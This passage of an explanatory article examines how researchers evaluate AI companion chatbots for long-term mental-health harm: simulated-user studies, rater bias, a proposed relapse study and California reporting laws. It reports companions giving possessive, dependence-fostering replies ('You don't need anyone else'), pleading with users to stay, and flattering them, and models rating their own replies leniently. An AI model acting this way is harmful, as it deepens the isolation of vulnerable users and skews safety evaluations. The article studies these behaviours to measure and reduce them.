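However, the share would fall even if a companion never changed. Suppose a companion scores 3 or 4 each day with equal probability. On day one, every trial matches its own first score, so the share is 100%. Half the trials start with a 4, and a single 3 on any later day pulls their average below 4 for good. The share would therefore drop to 75% on day two and 53% on day five, then level off at 50%. The same effect may help explain why GPT-5, the safest model overall, had the second-lowest share on day 30 (43.1%), since a model that starts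 near the top of the scale has more room to fall.

The companions may still have got worse. To check, researchers could shuffle the days in each trial and recalculate the share. If the curve looked the same, the passage of time had made no difference.

Testing the update rule requires a separate run in which the user's state stays frozen at its first-day values. If the companion no longer declined, then changes in the user had caused the decline, and its size would depend on an invented rule. Researchers could also pair the same user with a partner that gives only bland, safe replies. If the user still got worse, the user's decline was built into the simulation. The paper's main text reports none of these checks.

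### Nine personas on Replika

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* tests a commercial app instead of a model imitating one. Its nine personas have depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the outlook of an "incel", a man who resents women because he has no partner. Language models drafted the personas, and a clinical psychologist chose the best versions.

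The model playing each persona then filled in standard questionnaires, such as the Beck Depression Inventory, and scored in the severe or clinical range. These scores show that the model can act out a description, but not that it talks like a patient. It has probably seen such questionnaires in its training data. During the conversations, a second program checked each message against the persona and had the model rewrite about a quarter of the messages.

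Each persona spent 40 exchanges getting to know Replika, then went through nine risky scenarios of about 15 exchanges each. The 1,674 "dialogues" are pairs of messages, 186 per persona, or about three days of use at the 60 replies a day in the earlier example. The personas also had no psychological state that changed between sessions, so the results show how Replika responds at vulnerable moments, not what builds up over months.

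An automated rater labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. About 91% of all replies supported or mirrored what the persona said, and only 1.4% refused something or set a boundary. When the depressed personas withdrew from other people, 46.9% of replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A family rater might well call that reply overinvolved. None of the replies in the scenarios written specifically for anxiety were harmful. Character.AI gave the same personas harmful replies 35.7% of the time. The researchers chose scenarios likely to provoke harm, so these rates would not apply to everyday chats.

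The rater agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 replies, but this figure doesn't show how well it detects harmful ones. If 15% of the replies were harmful, a program that called every reply harmless would have been right 85% of the time. A better measure would be the share of harmful replies that the rater caught.

### Scripts based on reported cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to serious harm. In one, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment set out to meet a chatbot he believed was a real woman, fell on the way and later died. GPT-5 turned each case into 120 scenarios, 2,160 in all, with users of different ages, genders and incomes. It also wrote all the user's messages in advance, following the stages clinicians expect as such conditions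 worsen.

In one scenario, a young girl called Mia begins by chatting about her puppy. She later calls the chatbot her secret best friend, and finally cries and threatens to smash her iPad unless the chatbot comes back. Her messages are scripted and never respond to the chatbot's replies, so her decline would be the same however well it answered. The conversations also compress a long decline into an average of about 18 exchanges.

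A fixed script has the advantage of giving every model the same messages. An automated rater judged that 87% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 26% for Euryale, a community-made model popular for companion role-play. When neutral replies are excluded, the four models tested improved the situation 52% of the time in the first stage of a crisis and 65% in the fourth, so they seem to have handled open distress better than early hints of it.

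The rater's instructions complicate that finding. They included a description of the scenario and its expected ending, but not the earlier conversation. Knowing the ending could make an innocent early reply look worse. Without the conversation, the rater had no way to distinguish a first kind remark from one of many.

### What the clinicians checked

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* presents SIM-VAIL, a simulation that 27 doctors were asked to check. Each of its 30 simulated users combines one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for at most ten exchanges each time. The model playing the user had instructions to draw out unsafe replies.

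The doctors rated 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. They found 80% of the user messages broadly plausible or genuine and 1% clearly artificial. Their ratings of how concerning the replies were had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated rater's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The automated rater was therefore about as good as a second doctor, but the doctors did not agree with each other very closely.

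Most of the doctors did not give a specialty. Of the ten who did, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. More importantly for long-term use, the doctors saw only single exchanges, so they could confirm that a message sounded real but not that a person would change as the simulated user did. One psychiatrist, Veith Weilnhammer, rated 270 whole conversations and agreed well with the automated rater (0.73 out of 1), but Weilnhammer had helped design the study and run its experiments.

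### Do simulated users behave like people?

A simulated user can write realistic messages but still behave unrealistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The models gave all their information at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the service agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of complaining. Newer models may do better, but in this test more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

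Researchers who simulate patients describe similar faults. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts found a simulated client too agreeable, too shallow and too polished. The simulated clients in *PatientAct* (2026) scored 0.67 points (out of 5) higher for realistic resistance than those from the best earlier method, so at least some of these faults can be reduced.

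These faults could bias a test of companions in either direction. A simulated user who confides everything at once makes danger easy for the companion to spot, so the companion looks safer than it is. A simulated user who never gets bored or annoyed stays in conversations that a person would leave, which could make the companion look more dangerous than it is.

Simulated users may also be too much like one another. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) compares how emotions rise and fall in real and model-written therapy sessions. The correlation between one client's emotional course and another's was 0.02 for real clients and 0.22 for simulated ones. Both are low, but a hundred simulated users may still vary less than a hundred people and leave out the few whom a companion would harm most.

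By contrast, *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing AI assistants. But helping someone complete a task is quite different from keeping them company for months. To test whether the finding holds for companions, researchers could recruit people who resemble the simulated users' personas, have both groups talk to the same companion for the same number of days, and compare what they say and when they stop. As a precaution in routine tests, *PersonaChatBench* (2026) suggests checking whether the simulated user stayed consistent and reporting that separately from the assistant's score.

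### What a simulated month leaves out

Thirty days in Theater-Stage-Judge contain at most 210 exchanges, which the heavy user in the earlier example would reach in about three and a half days. If Ellen chats until two in the morning, the model playing her is just as alert the next day, and she has no boss to notice mistakes at work. A scene can mention a friend, but that friend can't get tired of cancelled dinners and stop calling. Much of the harm that worries clinicians such as Morrin would be to a person's sleep, work and friendships.

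Researchers could add scores for sleep and friendships, but the simulation would then need a figure for how much sleep a user loses by chatting late. Rather than guess, they could estimate such effects from diaries in which real users record their sleep, mood and social contact. They could then test whether the simulation predicts the later weeks of diaries that were not used to build it.

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) also give their simulated patients an inner state, including hopelessness and confidence in their own abilities, which changes over several therapy sessions. They argue that human testers can't reveal slow harm because testers are only playing a role, and they note that no study has shown that actors playing patients in clinical training can detect or predict deterioration. The same objection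 applies to a language model playing a patient, since its hopelessness is a number that another program calculates. That number is useful only if it matches what happens to real patients.

### When the same models play the user and rate the replies

In several of these studies, related models play the user, supply the replies and rate them:

| Study | Who plays or writes the user | Automated rater | Related models under test |
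| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen-Max or Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Qwen3 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 |
| *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | None named; it tests Replika and Character.AI |

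If the companion, the simulated user and the rater are related models, they may share blind spots. For example, if all three treat "I'm always here for you" as harmless kindness, the companion will write it, the simulated user will not become more dependent after hearing it, and the rater will approve it.

The SIM-VAIL researchers checked for this kind of bias. Ratings by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.91, and neither model generally favored its own developer's models. But when four of the tested models acted as raters, they rated their own replies as less concerning than the other raters did. The researchers also repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest chatbot, with GPT-5 as both user and rater. Sonnet 4.5's concern score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 10. This was still below the next-best chatbot's score of 3.0, but the two are not strictly comparable because the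 3.0 came from the original audit.

Using unrelated models for the different roles would reduce this problem, but models from different companies can still make the same mistake, and only people can reveal an error that all the models share. In *PatientAct*, human raters and an automated rater ranked the simulated clients differently.

### Simulated and real users over time

None of the four studies in the table reports comparing its simulated users with real users followed over the same period. The nearest comparisons cover single therapy sessions and customer-service tasks. Long-term records of real users are also scarce. According to RC Trust's *only time will tell* (2026), which announces a survey of long-term research on AI companions, most studies capture only one moment.

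Researchers could test simulated users by repeating the four-week trial of relationship-seeking models by Kirk and colleagues. To match the published results, the simulated users should become sadder at parting from the relationship-seeking versions while liking them less, with no difference in emotional health. If they became depressed, the update rule would be exaggerating harm. The researchers would have to make sure that the models simulating the users had not been trained on the published results.

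### Comparing two versions of a companion

Simulation is already useful for comparing companions under the same conditions. A company planning an update could run the old and new versions with the same personas and count how often each pleads with the user to stay. If pleading rose from 2 to 6 in every 100 replies, the company would have a reason to delay the update without assuming anything about how lonely the simulated users became.

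This comparison is cleanest when the simulated users follow a fixed script. If they respond to the companion instead, repeating each conversation and averaging the scores makes the results more reliable. In SIM-VAIL, the reliability of the scores rose from 0.75 for a single run to 0.90 for the average of three.

Researchers can also replay a simulated conversation from a chosen point, which is impossible with a person. In SIM-VAIL, researchers took conversations in which a chatbot had given its first seriously concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one and let both versions continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies were 0.41 points less concerning on the 10-point scale after the safer reply. The effect is small, but it shows that one reply can influence later ones.

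A comparison of two versions of a companion under identical conditions can still favour the wrong version if the simulated user reacts unrealistically to one of them. A very clingy version may put real people off, but a simulated user who never tires of affection would keep talking to it, so the company might conclude that it was more popular.

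## How could a companion's climate be measured in real use?

Researchers could follow people who are recovering from an illness and already use a companion, rate the replies they receive each week, and record who relapses. An automated rater would flag many harmless replies, though, and low mood could both change the conversations and lead to relapse. Most of the data is also held by the companies that run companions, and the main California law on companions doesn't require them to measure tone.

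In August 2026, a team of Google researchers and collaborators called for long-term records of chatbot conversations, ways to measure how people change as they use chatbots, and training methods that reduce long-term harm (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Measurements*). In their example, a user mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Within one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly conversations it may be a warning sign. The two transcripts could be equally long, so a researcher would need the dates to tell them apart.

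Mitchell and colleagues warn against using psychological scales to describe a chatbot, because its text only superficially resembles human behaviour. They would rather treat the chatbot as an intervention, like a drug, and measure its effects on people. Rating a companion for overinvolvement can fit this approach if the rating records what the user was exposed to and the user's health remains the outcome. The rating need not imply that the companion worries about anyone.

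### An illustrative study

The design below is an illustration, and nobody has run it. It would follow adults who have recovered from an episode of major depression in the past six months and already talk to a companion every week. Depression is a sensible choice because it is common, many companion users report it, and Vaughn and Leff's depressed patients relapsed after fairly little criticism. Recruiting existing users also avoids introducing vulnerable people to a new companion.

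Each week, participants send the researchers their conversations, with every message timestamped. Raters read each of the companion's replies alongside the preceding messages and code it for criticism, hostility, overinvolvement, warmth and sycophancy. A reply can receive more than one code. For example, "I'm so proud of you, but please don't go yet" shows both warmth and overinvolvement. The researchers analyse each code separately and never combine them into a single "high" rating.

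MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a public collection of tests that could supply some of the definitions. The collection defines 460 behaviours that chatbots should show and 349 that they should avoid. Its creators tested ten models on every behaviour in six scenarios, for a total of 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotionally oriented conversations, the models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time, and pet names and endearments 13.3% of the time. Researchers would probably need a narrower definition of soliciting engagement to distinguish a clingy companion from an attentive one.

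Experts agreed with ImpactBench's automated judge in 80.5% of assessments. In a separate panel, however, experts' agreement with one another varied widely by behaviour, so a study should borrow only definitions that people can apply consistently. MIT Media Lab also cautions that the scores come from stress tests, so they do not measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects users. The tests also cover models rather than finished products with their own memory and safeguards.

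Once a week, participants also rate, from 1 to 10, how critical the companion was of them and how much it crowded them or made it hard to leave. The first question adapts the perceived-criticism measure from family research. The second is new, so researchers would have to test it first. Participants also rate how critical their partner or closest relative was, since that person's criticism could explain a relapse that researchers might otherwise attribute to the companion.

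Users' ratings may differ from the raters' codes, for instance if a user chose a jealous character for fun. If relapse correlated more strongly with users' ratings than with the raters' codes, that would suggest the user's interpretation matters more than the wording.

Clinicians interview every participant every two months for a year and use fixed criteria to decide whether a relapse has occurred and when it began. They do not see the transcripts or ratings, because knowing that a companion had pleaded with a patient every night might make them quicker to call a bad fortnight a relapse. The analysis includes only exposure before the first symptoms returned, because a new episode can change how a person talks to a companion.

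### Adding up exposure

A measure of cumulative exposure should reflect both how long a person talks to a companion and what it says. One simple option is to multiply each week's hours by the share of replies with a particular code, then add up the weeks:

E = h₀s₀ + w·h₁s₁ + w²·h₂s₂ + w³·h₃s₃ + …

Here h is the hours of conversation in a week, and s is the share of replies coded as, for example, overinvolved. The subscript is the number of weeks before the current one, which is week 0. The weight w is between 0 and 1. If w is 1, every week counts equally, and if it is 0.5, each week counts half as much as the week after it.

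The table shows four invented weeks, with the last column using a w of 0.5:

| Week | Hours | Overinvolved replies | Hours × share | After weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 10 | 4% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 (current) | 15 | 6% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total | 40 | | 1.60 | 1.16 |

Without weighting, this user's exposure is 1.60 hours, equivalent to 96 minutes of nothing but overinvolved replies. Another user who had the same four weeks in reverse order would also score 1.60. With weighting, she would score only 0.41, because her worst week came first.

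The choice of w depends on how harm is assumed to build up. With w at 1, a clingy month does as much damage half a year later as it did at the time, and with w at 0, only the current week matters. Researchers could compare how well different values predict relapse, which would directly test whether harm accumulates. But as with Vaughn and Leff's cut-off, the best-fitting value would need testing on new participants.

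The formula also treats one hour at 8% as equal to eight hours at 1%, which may be wrong. In the family studies, more contact in low-rated homes was associated with less relapse, so the seven extra hours of mostly warm conversation might offset some or all of the harm. The analysis should also include hours and the share of coded replies as separate variables, and calculate exposure to warmth in the same way as exposure to overinvolvement.

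### Why most flags would be wrong

A user who receives 60 replies a day gets about 22,000 in a year, too many for people to code for every participant. An automated rater would have to search for likely cases first, and it would make mistakes. Researchers can measure its accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of overinvolved replies that it flags, and its specificity, the share of other replies that it does not flag.

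Imagine a rater with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10,000 replies of which 2% are truly overinvolved:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overinvolved | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not overinvolved | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. The rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, but there are so many harmless replies that the false flags outnumber the true ones.

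A test set can hide this problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* tested automated raters on sets in which one message in five showed the target behaviour. If 20% of replies were overinvolved, about 82% of the imaginary rater's flags would be correct. The paper warns that its precision figures would not hold at the much lower rates found in real conversations. Its raters also coded users' messages, so they would need new tests before anyone used them on a companion's replies.

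False flags would also distort the exposure score. If someone talked for 15 hours a week to a companion that was never overinvolved, 5% of its replies would still be flagged, giving a false exposure of 0.75 hours a week, more than the user in the earlier table received in her first three weeks combined. The score would mostly measure time spent talking, so a link with relapse might show only that people who were becoming ill talked more.

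Researchers can correct the average if they know the rater's error rates. In the example, 6.7% of replies are flagged. Subtracting the 5% false-flag rate and dividing by 0.85 (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1) gives the true rate, 2%. But a small error in the assumed rates can distort the result. If the specificity were really 94%, the same calculation, still assuming 95%, would give 3.2% instead of 2%. A rater's error rate could easily differ by a percentage point between a romantic character and a general assistant.

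A better solution is for trained people to check the flagged replies. If a user gets 420 replies a week, about 28 would be flagged, which a person could read in a few minutes. This would remove the false alarms but would not find the one in ten overinvolved replies that the rater missed. To estimate how many it missed, people would also have to read a random sample of unflagged replies. The sample would need to be large because only about one in 470 unflagged replies would be overinvolved.

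Human checkers have limits too, since Chen's raters disagreed about the less clear-cut replies. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports more encouraging results. Three to five people independently coded each transcript, and their median agreement was 0.76 out of 1 across the 36 codes for which the researchers could calculate it. The coders had practised on five transcripts in two rounds and discussed their disagreements.

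Automated raters may not be ready to work alone. In Prescott and colleagues' study of children's speech, the best model reached 38% balanced accuracy at choosing among seven codes for verbal exchange, compared with 14% for guessing. The team concluded that the models had picked up something meaningful but were not good enough to score speech on their own. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. Labels showing who was speaking improved results most consistently, and chat logs already include them.

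### How many people would the study need?

The number of participants needed depends mainly on how common relapse is and how large a difference the researchers want to detect. The table uses the common standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. The last column assumes that the study loses 62.9% of its participants, as the year-long study of Character.AI users did.

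| Relapse with high and low exposure | Needed per group | Needed in total | To recruit, with that loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% and 20% | 82 | 164 | About 440 |
| 12% and 10% | About 3,800 | About 7,700 | About 20,700 |

The first row is close to the pattern in the family studies. The second shows a small difference, as might exist among users in general, few of whom would become ill in a given year. This is the main practical reason to study people already at high risk. A clinic that interviewed its patients regularly might also have fewer dropouts than an online survey did.

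Even for the smaller study, researchers would have to ask about 11,000 patients to find 440 users, assuming that patients use companions at the 4% rate Pew found among US adults and that every user agrees to join. Patients with depression may well use companions at a higher rate, in which case researchers would need to ask fewer.

With 164 people and these relapse rates, the study would also record only about 49 relapses. That is enough to detect a doubling of risk, but probably too few to show whether criticism or overinvolvement was responsible, or whether harm from earlier weeks fades. This calculation is valid only if the researchers sort people correctly into high and low exposure. If false flags put some people in the wrong group, the two groups' relapse rates would be closer together and the study would need more participants.

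### When low mood changes the conversation

Low mood can make a person talk to a companion more. It can also change the replies, since a companion is more likely to express worry when a user says she is miserable. Exposure to overinvolvement then rises just before a relapse, even if it doesn't contribute to the relapse.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Of 200 users, 100 are in low mood, and 80 of those have high exposure. The other 100 are in normal mood, and 20 of those have high exposure. Whatever the companion says to them, 30% of the users in low mood relapse and 10% of the others do. As a result, 26% of the high-exposure group relapse, compared with 14% of the low-exposure group. High exposure would seem to nearly double the risk, although it had no effect.

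If researchers have measured mood, they can correct for this by weighting users. Only 20 of the 100 users in low mood had low exposure, so each of them counts five times, while each of the 80 with high exposure counts 1.25 times. After the same adjustment for users in normal mood, half of each exposure group is in low mood, and the false difference disappears because 20% of each group relapses.

Over several months the problem gets harder, because mood can also be a result of earlier exposure. If clingy replies in March make a user miserable in April, and her misery leads to a relapse in May, comparing only people who felt equally low in April would hide the harm. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding and deal with it by recalculating the weights each week from the person's mood and exposure up to that point, without holding later mood constant. The method works only if the weekly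 questions capture what matters, so a user who has stopped sleeping and hasn't told anyone could still bias the result.

Randomising the companion's manner would solve most of this. Half the participants might use a version that never pleads, never claims to have missed them and lets them leave at once, while the other half use the usual version. Because participants would be assigned at random, their mood at the start couldn't explain a difference in relapse. Mood would still influence the conversations during the trial, but any difference in mood that developed between the groups would be due to the companion's manner or to chance. Morrin suggests such experiments, under supervision, to compare levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a conversation.

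Such a trial is also easier to justify than one that makes a companion harsher, since it only removes behaviour that might do harm. But users could notice the change, and the trial might then measure the shock of losing a familiar character. Do and colleagues found more distress in forum posts after companies altered companions. Some participants might also switch to another app. And because the researchers would assign the companion's manner but not how long people use it, the trial would not show whether spending more time with a companion is itself harmful.

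### Linking conversations to health records

A company that runs a companion has the conversations but usually doesn't know who relapsed, and the hospitals that admit patients don't have the transcripts. To connect the two, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected chatbot-related episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and ideally link these to health records, which could show admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes in medication and self-harm.

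If clinicians collected transcripts only from people who had become ill, they couldn't calculate a risk. Finding that fifty relapsed patients had clingy companions would be little evidence of harm if the companions of people who stayed well were just as clingy. Morrin wants the system to produce "denominators and effect sizes" as well as anecdotes, so users who stay well must donate transcripts too. Health records also miss relapses that people never report to a doctor, so the illustrative study would still need its regular interviews.

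*From Reliance to Overreliance* gives an idea of how many people might donate their chats. Of 303 Replika and Character.AI users who answered a survey, 167 agreed to donate. The analysis excluded 37 of them because they had supplied only screenshots, which left 130. Only 63 of those had usable timestamps, which are needed to calculate weekly exposure. At that rate, about one in five, researchers would have to approach roughly 790 users to get complete data from 164. A study that arranged the exports in advance should do better, although people with the most embarrassing or distressing chats may still refuse.

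Chat logs are sensitive and can include details about relatives and friends who never agreed to be in a study. The researchers who analysed the donated chats ran their language models on their own computers, so no outside company received the text, and they paraphrased every quotation. Morrin recommends storing names separately from the data, working in secure research environments and strictly limiting access.

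A more private option would be to run the rater on the user's own phone and send researchers only the weekly hours and counts. But researchers then couldn't check which of the 28 flagged replies were false alarms. Participants could review their own flags, but they would be judging a companion they may be fond of. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves the device. Averages across thousands of people stay accurate despite the noise, but individual exposure scores, which the illustrative study depends on, might not.

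Researchers need to revisit consent during a year-long study, because someone who agrees to share chats while well may feel differently when ill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", which lets people revise their permission as a study goes on. Participants may also write differently if they know that somebody will read their messages. If a rater finds a suicidal message, the researchers will have to act on it, even though helping the person may prevent the relapse they were trying to count.

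### Asking about companions in the clinic

Clinicians can already ask patients about companions without seeing a transcript. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, set out an interview that covers five areas:

| Area | Example of what a clinician might ask |
| --- | --- |
| AI use | Which tools do you use, and how often? |
| Why | What needs does AI meet that other resources don't? |
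| Attachment | What is it like when you can't use it? |
| Reality and risk | Has it influenced decisions about your treatment? |
| Effect on functioning | Has it changed your sleep? |

One proposal is that clinicians record more than "uses ChatGPT". In its example of a useful note, a patient talks to ChatGPT for one to two hours a day for emotional support, feels understood by it, doesn't prefer it to people, and reports coping better with anxiety. Notes like this could help researchers find participants and compare them with patients who don't use companions.

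Hudon and colleagues based AWARE on their reading of the literature and did not design it as a measuring instrument. They have not validated it, and they say clinicians should not use it to screen patients or predict risk. Its suggested questions don't cover whether the AI criticises the patient or makes it hard to leave, so a study of conversational climate would have to add questions about both. The clinicians who judge relapse should not conduct the interview, because the answers would reveal details of the patient's AI use that they are not supposed to know.

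### What the law makes companies report

California was one of the first states to regulate companion chatbots. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for customer service and some other uses. From 1 July 2027, companies must report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

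- how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year
- their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts
- their procedures for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users

The report may contain nothing else, so it will not cover tone, dependence, hours of use or relapse. It cannot include information that identifies a user. Even the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, a larger share of users may be in crisis, the company may have more users, or its detector may be more sensitive. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Daily Journal points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

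A second Californian law, Adam's Law, comes much closer to addressing conversational climate, though only for children. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its requirements begin in July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

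*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. Several of these behaviours resemble overinvolvement or sycophancy, but the list does not mention criticising or insulting the child.

Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risk of severe psychological harm, among other harms, before they release a new or substantially changed one. They must describe how they tested for it and cite any public benchmarks they consulted, so a test such as ImpactBench could become part of these assessments. An independent auditor must check their compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until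 2032, which could leave out many smaller companion apps.

The law gives researchers little information. Companies must publish a high-level summary of each audit, but any full report they send to the Attorney General stays confidential. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version lists a process for qualified researchers among the Attorney General's duties, but the final law omits it. The final law requires the Attorney General to open a channel for public complaints by 2028. Complaints can reveal new problems, but, like Reddit screenshots, they don't show how common those problems are.

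Other states have mostly followed the same pattern. By the end of July 2026, 16 had passed chatbot laws, and JCOTS describes annual reports on safety measures and adverse incidents as a typical requirement. A Virginia bill that has not passed would go further by requiring companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent, take steps to reduce the risk, and report any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to the chatbot within 15 days. To comply, companies would have to follow individual users over time. This would produce some of the data researchers lack, but it would also mean closer monitoring of private conversations.

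Congress had not passed a chatbot law when JCOTS published its report in August 2026. One proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect the mental health of minors. It would also prevent states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.
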